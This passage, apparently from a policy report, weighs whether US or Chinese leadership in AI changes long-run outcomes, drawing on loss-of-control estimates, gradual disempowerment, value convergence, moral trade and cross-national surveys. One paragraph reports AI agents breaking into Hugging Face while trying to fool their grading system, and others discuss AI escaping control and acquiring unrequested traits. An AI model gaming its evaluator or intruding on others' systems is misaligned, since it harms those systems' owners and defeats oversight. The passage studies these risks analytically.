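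| Trade satisfies nearly everyone | People with different values each hold some resources, want different things from them and can make bargains that last |

These arguments matter even to a reader who is unsure of them. If there is a 50% chance that one of them holds, the expected difference in outcome between two leaders is half what it would otherwise be.

### If AI escapes any developer

In the simple model, the gap between A and B is q × s × 0.2, where q is the chance that people keep control of AI and s is the chance that the leader's present institutions still govern. With s at 0.5, the gap is 0.08 when q is 0.8 but only 0.01 when q is 0.1. Someone who expects AI to escape almost any developer's control therefore has little reason to care which constitution the developer is subject to.

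But a low q makes small differences in caution more important. If A has a 10% chance of keeping control, B becomes the better leader once its chance exceeds about 12%. So the argument works only if the leaders are almost equally bad at controlling AI. The evidence on American and Chinese caution is far too weak to rule out a gap of two percentage points.

Systems that escape human control might also differ depending on who trained them. If Davidson is right that a system can reject human control and still have fairly kind goals, its developers' efforts would matter even after they lost control. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI would want control at all. Natural selection made animals treat one another as rivals, while people select AI for being useful, which encourages flattery more than ambition.

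AI systems can do harm without wanting to dominate anyone, though. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were trying to fool the system grading them, which looks more like cheating in an exam than a bid for power, but they still broke into another company. Also, selection will favor AI that is useful to people only as long as people do the selecting.

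### If competition decides

Competition can bring about major changes that almost nobody would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future shaped this way an *evolutionary future* and gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. On this account, farming would have spread in much the same way whichever band of hunter-gatherers was strongest when it began.

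*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could have a similar effect even if every system did what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, which gives workers money to spend on what they want, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI does people's work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and planners similarly falls behind.

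Kulveit and colleagues warn that obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them, much as in an oil state.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, applied the argument to democracy in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their people and gave them political power had stronger armies and economies, and that AI would remove this advantage. If 30% or 40% of citizens had no work and could spend all day blocking roads, he expects even a democratic government would have to restrict protest to survive. He thinks competition would force whichever party was in power to do much the same, so he doesn't fear any particular one. If he is right, AI would erode the difference between the United States and China that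 makes many people want the United States to lead.

Competition could also change how the eventual leader behaves before it gets ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries willing to cut corners on safety or ethics might grow faster, and that more scrupulous countries might lower their standards to keep up. A might then be able to keep its lead only by behaving as B would have.

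A small experiment shows how selection can change AI systems in ways nobody asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 AI agents with slightly different written instructions ran services that answered arithmetic questions. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, with altered instructions. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market didn't directly reward. But the experimenters set the rules of this market, as governments partly do for real ones, so who governs may still affect which traits survive.

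Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to explain why well-designed AI might not stay that way. In the model, an aligned AI system uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses all of them to copy itself. When people prosper, every family of AI systems benefits, including those that did nothing to help, so helping gives no competitive advantage by itself. It becomes an advantage if related systems sometimes fail together and people choose to restore the ones that helped them. That advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems helped, or if AI systems get good enough at restoring themselves. Checking which ones helped also takes effort, so everyone is tempted to leave it to others. If A's developers built better-behaved AI than B's, the difference might therefore fade once AI no longer needed people.

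The first developers' influence might not fade if they planned for AI preferences to change. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) uses evolutionary game theory to study which principles could keep AI agents caring for people even as the agents' preferences evolve. It draws a comparison with how generosity survives in human groups whose members punish anyone who exploits it. If such principles exist, the first developer to adopt them could have a lasting influence. Lo and Zhao's own advice, to set up accurate evaluation and rewards while people still can, also needs a leader willing to follow it.

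*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like Kulveit's for assuming that AI progress continues unchallenged. People did challenge it in September, when Amodei called for a slower pace, but the White House accord that followed didn't require a slowdown. This is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues would expect, since they think those who resist competitive pressure lose out to those who don't.

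Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government that bans profitable but unwanted practices, strong agreements between states, or defences so good that each state can ignore its rivals. If competition is certain to decide the future without any of them, the probability that it does so is at least the chance that all three fail to appear. For example, if the chance of a world government is 40%, the chance of strong agreements is 30% when there is no world government, and the chance of strong defences is 50% when there is neither, the minimum is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues from theories of international relations that humanity, if it survives, will probably unite under some world system of governance, which would lower this minimum.

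A country that gained a decisive strategic advantage could become the world government. It would have no rivals to keep up with, so its choices would matter a great deal. Competition therefore makes the choice of leader unimportant mainly if nobody gets far enough ahead to end it. It doesn't remove the risk that a Chinese or American dictator will lock in bad values. At most, it might change what the winner wants before it wins.

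Selection also takes time. Assadi points out that rapid technological change keeps altering which practices are advantageous, so selection on institutions may be weak until progress slows. AI systems that can copy and modify themselves could evolve much faster than institutions, but even they may evolve too slowly to affect the outcome if people make the lasting decisions within a decade or two.

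### If reflection leads everyone to the same values

A more hopeful idea is that wise advice would lead any ruler to adopt good values. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call this *widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence* and examine it in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Convergence is widespread if most people with power come to share a moral view, accurate if that view is correct, and motivational if they act on it. They must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, even if it means dropping their current projects.

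With convergence like this, even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a *mostly-great future*, which *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines as one at least half as good as what humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who commented on their drafts believed a dictator would have a good chance of doing this.

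The belief that people's moral views will converge has some support. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and attitudes to slavery and to women have improved over the past few centuries. Superintelligent AI could correct factual mistakes and find moral arguments that no human has thought of. If most moral disagreement comes from mistakes, it should shrink as people stop making them.

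Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer both want to cure diseases. But if they could redesign minds, the first might create beings in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a waste. So even if people with different values want similar things now, they may want very different things once they can change much more about the world.

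Some past agreement also came from outside pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A ruler with no rivals would face no such pressure to conform.

Better advice helps only leaders who want it. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their aims and ask them how to achieve those aims. A ruler could likewise ask superintelligent AI how to build the ideal religious state without asking whether to build one. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who wants to buy their partner a birthday present but suspects that after countless years of moral reflection they would spend the money on strangers, and most people in that position would still buy the present.

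A major objection to expecting the same outcome whoever leads depends on whether there are moral facts. According to *moral realism*, some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. People who reflected well might then discover the same facts, but the truth could be very strange, and they might not want to act on it. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, a ruler who suspects that the truth would require sacrifices has a reason to avoid learning it. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, a ruler could accept the truth and ignore it, just as many people accept that they should give more to charity but don't.

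*Anti-realism* denies that there are such facts. On one common version, what is good for the future is whatever a person would want after reflecting in the way they think best. If this is right, people are more likely to act on their conclusions but much less likely to reach the same ones. Even two people who concluded that only pleasure matters would, to want the same future, have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. They might also disagree about how to reflect, for example how far to trust their first intuitions.

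These objections are strong if the target is as narrow as Moorhouse and MacAskill think. But if American and Chinese leaders both came to want the same future, even a mediocre one, it would make no difference which of them led. They might agree simply because their AI advisers had similar training, since some developers train models on the answers of other companies' models. That kind of agreement is easier to imagine than everyone finding the moral truth, but it wouldn't make the result good.

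### If everyone gets rich and trades

Rulers might also do good without becoming much better people. Most people soon have enough food and comfort for themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help more people. MacAskill represents this with the formula U = f(x) + y, where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on others. Each extra unit of x adds less to U than the one before, while each unit of y adds the same amount.

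If f(x) is 10 × ln(x), for example, a person spends the first 10 units of income on themselves and everything else on others. They give away half of an income of 20 and 99% of an income of 1,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect future decision-makers to be millions or billions of times richer than people today, so even a ruler who cared only slightly about others might spend almost everything on them.

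But selfish wishes can be unlimited too. A ruler might want more galaxies as collector's items, more shrines to themselves, or more than a rival has. Today's billionaires give away little relative to their wealth. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. MacAskill adds that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. Some may also give away much of their wealth later. The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence about what they will eventually do with their money, but it gives little support to the hope that great wealth makes people generous.

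Trade could help even if most people stayed selfish, as in the earlier example of the minority that cares about distant galaxies. Groups can also share the same resources, so people who value only pleasure and people who value wisdom might build a society that is both happy and wise. Superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts and find bargains that people would miss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, and that it might need only a small minority with the right values. They set the minimum at about one person in a million, or some 8,000 today.

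Trade works less well when everyone's values are *linear* in resources, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much. Two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes have little to exchange. Sharing an interest can even make bargaining harder. Two religious groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods might each find it easier to bargain with environmentalists than with each other.

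Great wealth could make this problem common, because once people have satisfied their limited wants, only the unlimited ones are left. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 100 is altruistic, altruists would make up about a tenth of the people with linear values. Without useful trades, altruists might end up with only about a tenth of the resources that people with linear values compete for.

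Threats could do more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats and use the rest well. If good and bad count equally, the future loses two percentage points of its value. If bad things count 100 times as much as good ones, the future is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that any stable legal system could reliably prevent such threats.

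Trade also fails if one person or a small group has all the power and no need to bargain, so it can't make a dictator in Washington and a dictator in Beijing equally good. It can reduce the difference between two leaders only if both would leave other people with property, keep contracts and punish extortion, which depends on their institutions. Even then, what each side gets from a bargain depends on what it could do without one, so a leader that starts with most of the resources will probably keep most of them.

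### If values converge only within a country

To decide which possibilities matter most, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three scenarios in which people have good conditions for reflection. In the first, people who start with different preferences almost never end up with the same values. In the second, humans generally converge with one another but not with AI systems or aliens. In the third, a fairly high proportion of humans, AI systems and aliens all converge.

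Many people believe that only humans would converge, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find this scenario less plausible than the other two. If only a narrow range of futures is very good, the preferences that humans happen to share are too vague to lead everyone to one of them. Something stronger would have to make people converge, such as moral arguments that are better than their rivals, and it would probably make other intelligent beings converge with them.

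They mention a version of this scenario in which the people who converge are fellow citizens, or followers of the same religion. A person who wants their own country to lead because it shares their values may be relying on this version. Their argument requires Americans, for example, to reach roughly the same values after long reflection, and Chinese people to reach different ones. If nobody converges, American rulers will also end up far from what this person would want, and if nearly everyone converges, Chinese rulers will reach the same values as American ones.

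A person might give 45% to no convergence, 45% to broad convergence, 8% to convergence among humans only and 2% to convergence only among fellow citizens. Suppose a future that people keep control of is worth 0.5 if its rulers have converged with this person and 0.05 if they haven't. Leadership by their own country is then better only in the 2% case, where it adds 0.45, so its expected advantage is 0.009, compared with the 0.2 that the worked example assumed for A's present institutions. If the chance of convergence only among fellow citizens were 20%, with the other chances reduced to match, the advantage would be 0.09, so the result depends heavily on that chance.

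People's values may converge only partly. A fellow citizen's values might end up a little closer to one's own than a foreigner's, and surveys of different countries offer some evidence about how far apart people start. Someone may also want their own language or religion to survive for its own sake, which is a reason to favour their country but not to think its leadership would be better for everyone.

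Even if people would broadly converge, a leader's institutions still matter, because people converge only under good conditions. A government that let people question its values and hear unwelcome advice would make convergence more likely than one that banned certain conclusions in advance. This argument favours whichever country has those freedoms, including a foreign one, and would stop favouring a country that lost them.

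Someone who expects no convergence of values might conclude that they should seek as much power as possible for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill counter that a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future, by their own standards, by about one part in a million. If there is broad convergence, and a future in which humanity survives is worth 10% of the best one, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 does as much good. This argument is weaker for a head of state, who starts with far more than a billionth of the world's power. But if values don't converge, voters have little reason to help a head of state gain more power.

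A narrow target can also make leaders look more alike than they are. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects to a model in which MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply factors between zero and one, so no future can count as worse than nothing. Two leaders who both miss the target therefore score close to zero, even if one would create a dull but pleasant future and the other would create vast numbers of suffering digital workers. MacAskill set out mainly to discuss how to make good futures better, but someone choosing a leader also has to consider which one is more likely to make the future terrible.

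### When the leader matters less

These arguments don't help determine which leader is better. If A's lead would be better or worse than B's by 0.08 when the leader matters, a 75% chance that the leader makes no difference reduces the expected difference to 0.02 but doesn't change its direction.

But the side effects of trying to change the leader may not shrink by as much. The push in the worked example could afford to lower q by up to 0.76 percentage points, or by about 0.2 if there was only a one in four chance that the leader mattered. That second limit depends on how good controlled futures are when the leader makes no difference:

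| Value of a controlled future when the leader makes no difference | Largest fall in q that the push can afford, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.8, because reflection or trade goes well | 0.14 |
| 0.52, the average in the worked example before the push | 0.19 |
| 0.05, because competition decides | 0.59 |

The push can justify the least added risk when everyone is likely to do well, because changing the leader then gains little and losing control does a lot of harm. Broad convergence might make loss of control less harmful, since escaped AI systems could also come to have good values. If a future run by them were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the limit in the table's first row would rise from 0.14 to 0.30 points, still less than half of 0.76.

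In the last row, people have less to lose if AI escapes, so the limit is closer to the original one. But a push could also make competition more likely to decide the future. Suppose an agreement between the United States and China would raise the value of a controlled future from 0.05 to 0.52, and the push makes that agreement one percentage point less likely. The loss is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.47, or about 0.004, while the gain from a better leader is only 0.001. A push that made the agreement more likely would do good even if A and B were equally good leaders.

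If AI will probably escape any developer's control, q starts low, but the push still breaks even when it cuts q by just under 1% of its starting value. This argument alone therefore doesn't make side effects more important relative to the choice of leader.

Who leads still matters. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* models a related worry, that the outcome may already be settled. A 10% chance that humanity flourishes might mean that people's choices now will decide the outcome, or that failure is almost certain, with a small chance that success is instead guaranteed. Allowing for this uncertainty makes work on flourishing look about half as promising. If the benefit of a better leader also fell by half, the push in the worked example could still lower q by up to 0.38 points without doing net harm.

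Martin, in *SDM's Shortform*, worries about the growing cooperation between authoritarian states but doesn't support racing to beat China, because he also thinks an AI arms race would be extremely bad. For someone who shares both worries, the chip ban is a better idea if it gives developers time for safety work and gets China to negotiate, and a worse one if it makes both governments hurry.

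## What surveys show about values in different countries

Surveys give some idea of how far apart American and Chinese values currently are, though they can't show what either public would value after long reflection. The values most likely to matter for the far future include concern for future people, patience, generosity towards foreigners, concern for animals and digital minds, tolerance, and opposition to unchecked leaders. On present evidence, Americans are more tolerant and probably more patient. Neither public clearly cares more about future people, and there is too little evidence on the other values to say which does better.

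### Concern for future people

*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It reports an online survey of 3,619 people in seven countries, including 494 Americans and 498 Chinese, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated twelve statements about duties to future people from 0 (highly inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate).

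| People living today should... | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| avoid harming future people | 4.95 | 4.90 |
| make sure their actions don't end humanity and civilisation | 4.91 | 5.21 |
| care for future generations and promote their well-being | 4.88 | 5.22 |
| maximise the total well-being of present and future people | 4.65 | 4.86 |
| Average of all twelve statements | 4.77 | 4.99 |

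China's slightly higher average may only reflect who answered the survey. In the Chinese sample, 85% had a degree, compared with 33% of the Americans, and 92% lived in cities, compared with 36% of the Americans. Only two of the Chinese respondents were in the oldest of three age groups. People in cities tended to give higher scores, and once Hiromitsu and colleagues adjusted for differences like these, the remaining gap between China and the United States was small enough to be due to chance.

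People in some countries also agree more with almost any statement. One way to correct for this is to subtract each country's average score from its score on a given statement. This shrinks China's lead on preventing the end of humanity from 0.30 points to 0.08. But the correction would also hide a real difference if Chinese people cared more about every duty to the future.

*How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) reports an older survey, from 2019, that found much larger differences between countries. More than 1,000 people in each of four countries rated, from 0 to 10, how much they cared about the quality of life of people not yet born. In China, 95% answered 5 or higher, compared with 83% in Spain, 74% in Sweden and 54% in South Korea. The survey didn't include the United States. China's figure was further from South Korea's than from Spain's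 or Sweden's, so Asian values in general wouldn't explain why it was so high.

Fairbrother and colleagues put little weight on these national differences, because a translated question can mean something different to people in another culture. Their Chinese sample stopped at age 50, while the European samples went up to 65. In all four countries, older people expressed less concern for future generations. Hiromitsu and colleagues found the opposite in their seven countries, so the effect of age also seems to depend on whom researchers ask and how they ask.

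People can say they care about future generations without giving anything up to help them. Fairbrother and colleagues found that people in all four countries they surveyed were less willing to support policies against global warming or national debt if the policies meant higher taxes. Trust in institutions predicted support for these policies about as well as concern for future generations did. A country whose people care a lot about the future could therefore still do little for it if they distrust their government.

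It is also unclear which future people respondents have in mind. Someone thinking of their grandchildren might give a high score without caring about anyone born in the year 3000. The Conversation (2026) describes American surveys, with 1,000 respondents in total, that ask how many future generations society should consider when making decisions. Asking the same question in China would give a better comparison, since the supposed benefits of an AI lead could last for thousands of years.

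Probably only a minority of people think improving the far future should be a moral priority. *The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports that about 25% of participants endorsed this view, called *longtermism*. Even if the true figure were 30% in one country and 20% in another, most people in both would have other priorities.

Differences in concern for future generations may also partly reflect wealth. *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern and the Future* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 countries and found that poorer and more unequal ones scored lower on measures of concern for future generations and farsighted policy. In a separate experiment with 1,264 Americans, participants who were randomly given more resources to divide allocated more to future generations, but not a larger share of what they had. If AI made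 every country rich, people might do more for the future without caring more about it.

### Patience and generosity

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured patience and altruism using a 2012 survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, with about 1,000 people in a typical country and 2,574 in China. To measure patience, they mainly asked people to make five choices between money today and a larger sum in a year, changing the later sum after each choice. To measure altruism, they asked how much of an unexpected €1,000 (adjusted for local incomes) people would donate and how willing they were to give to good causes.

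The table shows each region's average in standard deviations from the world average. The last column shows the share of variation among people that lies between countries.

| | United States, Canada and Australia | South and East Asia | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.73 | 0.00 | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 0.26 | 0.13 | 12.3% |
| Trust in other people | 0.23 | 0.04 | 8.2% |

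China is only one of 13 countries in the Asian average, so its own scores could be quite different. Scores also overlap a lot between regions. If scores in each region roughly followed a bell curve with the usual spread, a random person from the first region would be more patient than a random person from the second about 71% of the time, and more altruistic only about 54% of the time.

The psychologist Geert Hofstede's index of long-term orientation, another well-known measure of patience, is based mainly on surveys of IBM employees. It rates Asian and Eastern European countries as considerably more patient than Falk and colleagues found. The index includes questions about thrift and persistence, but also about national pride and doing a service to a friend. Falk and colleagues' ranking is probably better, because their questions come closer to what economists mean by patience and their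 samples represent whole populations. But someone who would wait a year for a larger payment to themselves may not care at all about people living centuries from now.

None of these questions measures whether people care about foreigners as much as about fellow citizens, since someone who donates to charity may be giving to a local school. Smeltz and Dong, in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, report parallel surveys in China and the United States. Both publics think that trade and international engagement benefit their own country, though to different degrees. We can learn little about impartiality from this, because a person can want their country to lead the world purely for that country's benefit. A better question would be how many foreigners' lives matter as much to the respondent as one fellow citizen's.

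### Tolerance

The World Values Survey has the longest record on tolerance. More than 400,000 people in 76 countries answered the same 40 questions about values in repeated rounds between 1981 and 2022. Countries' answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40.

Countries moved apart most on questions about individual freedom and obedience. The spread between countries grew by 141% on how justifiable people consider homosexuality and by 42% on how important they consider obedience in children. Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more tolerant on average, while the averages for Asia and Africa hardly changed. The United States is therefore on the more tolerant side of a gap that has grown, and China is on the less tolerant side.

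Higher incomes haven't removed this gap. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the difference between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

The divergence in values has slowed over time, and the survey's eighth wave, which runs from 2024 to 2026, should show whether it is continuing. The divergence is weak evidence about whether careful reflection with good advice would make people's values more alike, because four decades of ordinary politics and economic growth are very different from that kind of reflection.

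Tolerance could matter to the far future because moral trade depends on majorities not banning what minorities value. But the survey questions are only loosely related to this kind of tolerance. Many people who now accept homosexuality grew used to it over decades and might be much less tolerant of an unfamiliar group, such as people who want to alter their own minds.

### Animals and digital minds

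Surveys of duties to the future are mostly about people, though most future minds may be digital. All twelve of Hiromitsu and colleagues' statements concern human beings, including the one about keeping nature clean, which is about the world that future people will live in. A country could therefore get the maximum score of 6 and still treat animals and digital minds terribly.

Animal cruelty laws offer some indirect evidence about attitudes toward animals, but they are a poor reason to expect better treatment of digital minds in the United States than in China. American federal and state laws punish cruelty to animals, while China has no general national law against it. But American laws largely exempt ordinary farming practices, and both countries raise billions of animals, many of them in factory farms. Digital workers would probably have more in common with farm animals than with pets,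 because their owners would profit from using them.

### Support for unchecked leaders

MacAskill and Hadshar's Forethought paper on world government reports that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a democratic AI project. A version with footnotes, Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, lists those countries as the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. MacAskill and Hadshar cite this difference as evidence for preferring a coalition of democracies to a worldwide electorate.

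In the survey behind these numbers, the figure for the typical country is much lower. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* reports that a median of 31% of people across 24 countries called at least one of two systems good: rule by a strong leader who makes decisions "without interference from parliament or the courts", or rule by the military. The share ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 2023 survey covered 3,576 Americans and 27,285 people in the other 23 countries.

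MacAskill and Hadshar don't explain how they got 64%, but weighting each country by its population would give about that figure. India has roughly two fifths of the people in these countries, so its 85% would contribute about 35 points. A population-weighted average is reasonable for an argument about a world in which everyone has one vote, while the median describes a typical country. Neither figure can be used to compare the United States with China, because the survey didn't include China.

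Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports that at least a quarter of Americans think rule by a strong leader without checks would be a good way to govern. Support for this idea is generally lower in richer countries, but the United States, the richest country surveyed, showed more support than about half of the others. Among Americans under 30, 38% approved of either a strong leader or military rule, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over.

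People who approve of authoritarian rule don't necessarily prefer it to democracy. A median of 77% across the 24 countries also approved of representative democracy, so many people must have approved of both. When interviewers asked an open-ended question about how to improve democracy, no more than 1% of respondents in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic.

Answers from a one-party state are even harder to interpret. In figures from Vietnam published by Brewminate (2026), 87% approved of representative democracy and 70% approved of military rule, but only 42% approved of a strong leader without checks, and 47% disapproved. Perhaps many Vietnamese see their present government as a representative democracy, or see the army as the force that won the country's independence. Chinese people might well interpret the same questions differently from Americans.

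### Guarded answers

Researchers in China also have to be careful about what they ask. Hiromitsu and colleagues asked people elsewhere about their political ideology, but in China they described the question as one about social views. Fairbrother and colleagues asked about trust in universities, the news media, business and the national legislature. In China, 87% of respondents had an average trust score of at least 5 out of 10, compared with 32% in South Korea. Some of that trust is probably real, since living standards in China have risen greatly, but people may hesitate to tell a stranger that they distrust the national congress.

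A *list experiment* can reduce this problem. Researchers show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Some list experiments in China have found less support for the government than direct questions do.

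Questions about future generations are less dangerous to answer honestly than questions about government, so China's high scores on them are more trustworthy. But officials and teachers everywhere praise caring for the next generation, so some respondents in every country probably give the answer they think they should. The pressure to do so may differ between countries.

### The public and the people in control

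Even accurate surveys describe whole populations, but a president, a chief executive or a few engineers may control the most capable AI. Nationality is a poor guide to what such people value. In Falk and colleagues' data, 86.5% of the variation in patience is among people in the same country. Random errors in people's answers inflate this figure, but the true differences within countries would still be larger than those between them unless errors made up at least 73% of all the variation.

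The way people reach power could also matter more than national averages. Suppose 25% of people in country A and 20% in country B care strongly about the far future. In B, these people are as likely as anyone else to end up controlling AI, but in A they are only half as likely, perhaps because they are less ruthless. The chance that the controller cares strongly is then about 14% in A and 20% in B, even though a larger share of A's population cares strongly.

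AI researchers who answered a 2019 survey overwhelmingly opposed their colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, though they objected less to other military work, such as logistics software. A strong majority wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority. These answers suggest that many AI researchers care about limiting dangerous uses of AI, but they don't show that researchers can impose those limits on their employers, and Google later dropped its pledge on weapons.

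Similar surveys of the people who run governments and AI companies would be more useful, but these people have little reason to answer candidly. Evidence about their values comes mostly from their actions and from speeches written for an audience. American and Chinese presidents have spent decades competing for power, and their values may differ more from those of ordinary citizens in their own countries than the values of ordinary Americans and Chinese differ from each other.

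Institutions also affect whether the public's values influence decisions. Law and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups could use up a shared resource or leave it for later groups. When each person decided alone, a selfish minority used too much and cooperation with future groups collapsed. When the groups held binding votes, the generous majority could restrain the minority, and the resource lasted. The game was far simpler than national politics, and real voters often reject taxes that would help future people. But the experiment shows that people with the same values can leave very different amounts to the future under different rules. If one person controlled the most capable AI and could ignore everyone else, a generous majority in either the United States or China would have no way to restrain that person.

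## Bias towards one's own country or company

Surveys can show how values differ between countries, but someone has to judge whose values and institutions would be better for the future. Most people who make that judgement about AI already belong to one side. If Amodei had grown up in Shanghai and gone to work for Moonshot, he might argue just as sincerely for a Chinese lead. An engineer who considers Anthropic the most careful laboratory might say the same of Google DeepMind if Google had hired her first.

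### Favouring one's own group

Psychologists often measure this bias with games in which people can give up money to help someone else. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis of such experiments, found that people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group than with outsiders. If cooperation roughly follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with their own group cooperates more than a random person dealing with outsiders about 59% of the time. The bias was weaker (0.19) when the two sides didn't depend on each other, as when one person divides some money, and stronger (0.42) when each person's result also depended on what the other did.

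Nationality has a similar effect. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people each play 12 rounds of a game with different partners, who were compatriots, foreigners or people of unknown nationality. In each round a player had 10 units of mostly imaginary money, and any they gave away doubled in value for the partner. People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, though in three of them the difference could have been chance. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, with 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. The average effect was about as large when nobody else would see the choice, so people weren't just trying to look loyal.

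In both works, people mainly tried to help their own side, not to hurt the other. But Romano and colleagues also found that people expected more generosity from compatriots. If a government thinks a rival is less likely to hold back than it really is because the rival is foreign, it may start an AI race that neither side wants. The game can't show how large this error would be, since the players had less than half an hour's wages at stake and, unlike governments, had no intelligence reports.

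### Proposals from the other side

*Reactive devaluation* means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real Israeli government peace plan. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who knew it came from their own government. In another experiment, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. The opponent can also be a rival party at home. Jewish hawks, but not doves, thought a proposal was bad for their own people when they believed it came from Israel's dovish government.

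Some of this discounting is reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an enemy's support for it is useful information. If China's government welcomed a change to American chip controls, an American senator would have some reason to suspect that the change helps China. The reasoning is weaker for an agreement to prevent loss of control over AI, because both governments would gain from it and should want it even if its terms favor neither.

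Rivals also tend to see each other as threats, which psychologists call *mirror-image perceptions*. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade with United States* reports that 73% of the Chinese public consider the United States a threat to national security. In China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity*, 83% consider it a threat because of its position on Taiwan. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* asked whether China's economic or military power was the greater threat, only 13% of Americans said China was no threat. The American question invited people to name a threat, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

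Both publics could be right, since two strong countries can endanger each other. But if each is equally sure that the other is the dangerous one, their certainty does little to show which would be the better leader. Opinion also varies within each country. Only 42% of the wealthiest Chinese respondents saw the United States as a threat, and Lin and Ralston (2026) found only weak evidence that Americans agree about the threat from China.

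### What outsiders think

People who belong to neither side can provide a check on these judgements. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of 25 countries, not including China.

| Share who trust each to regulate AI effectively | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| Americans | 43% | 44% | 13% |

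Americans' trust in the United States as a regulator is 31 points higher than their trust in China, but the gap between the medians is only 10 points. Outsiders seem to agree with Americans about the order but to see a much smaller difference. Suppose the gap in value between A and B in the worked example shrank in the same proportion, from 0.2 to about 0.065. The push would then stop being worthwhile if it lowered the chance of keeping control of AI by more than about 0.25 percentage points, instead of 0.76. Trust in a regulator is a poor measure of how good the future would be, so this only illustrates how much a correction for bias could matter.

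People outside the United States and China have loyalties too. Only 7% of people in Japan, an American ally with its own disputes with China, trust China to regulate AI. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trust China than distrust it, and at least half also trust the United States. People are also more likely to trust a country they like. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% with an unfavourable view.

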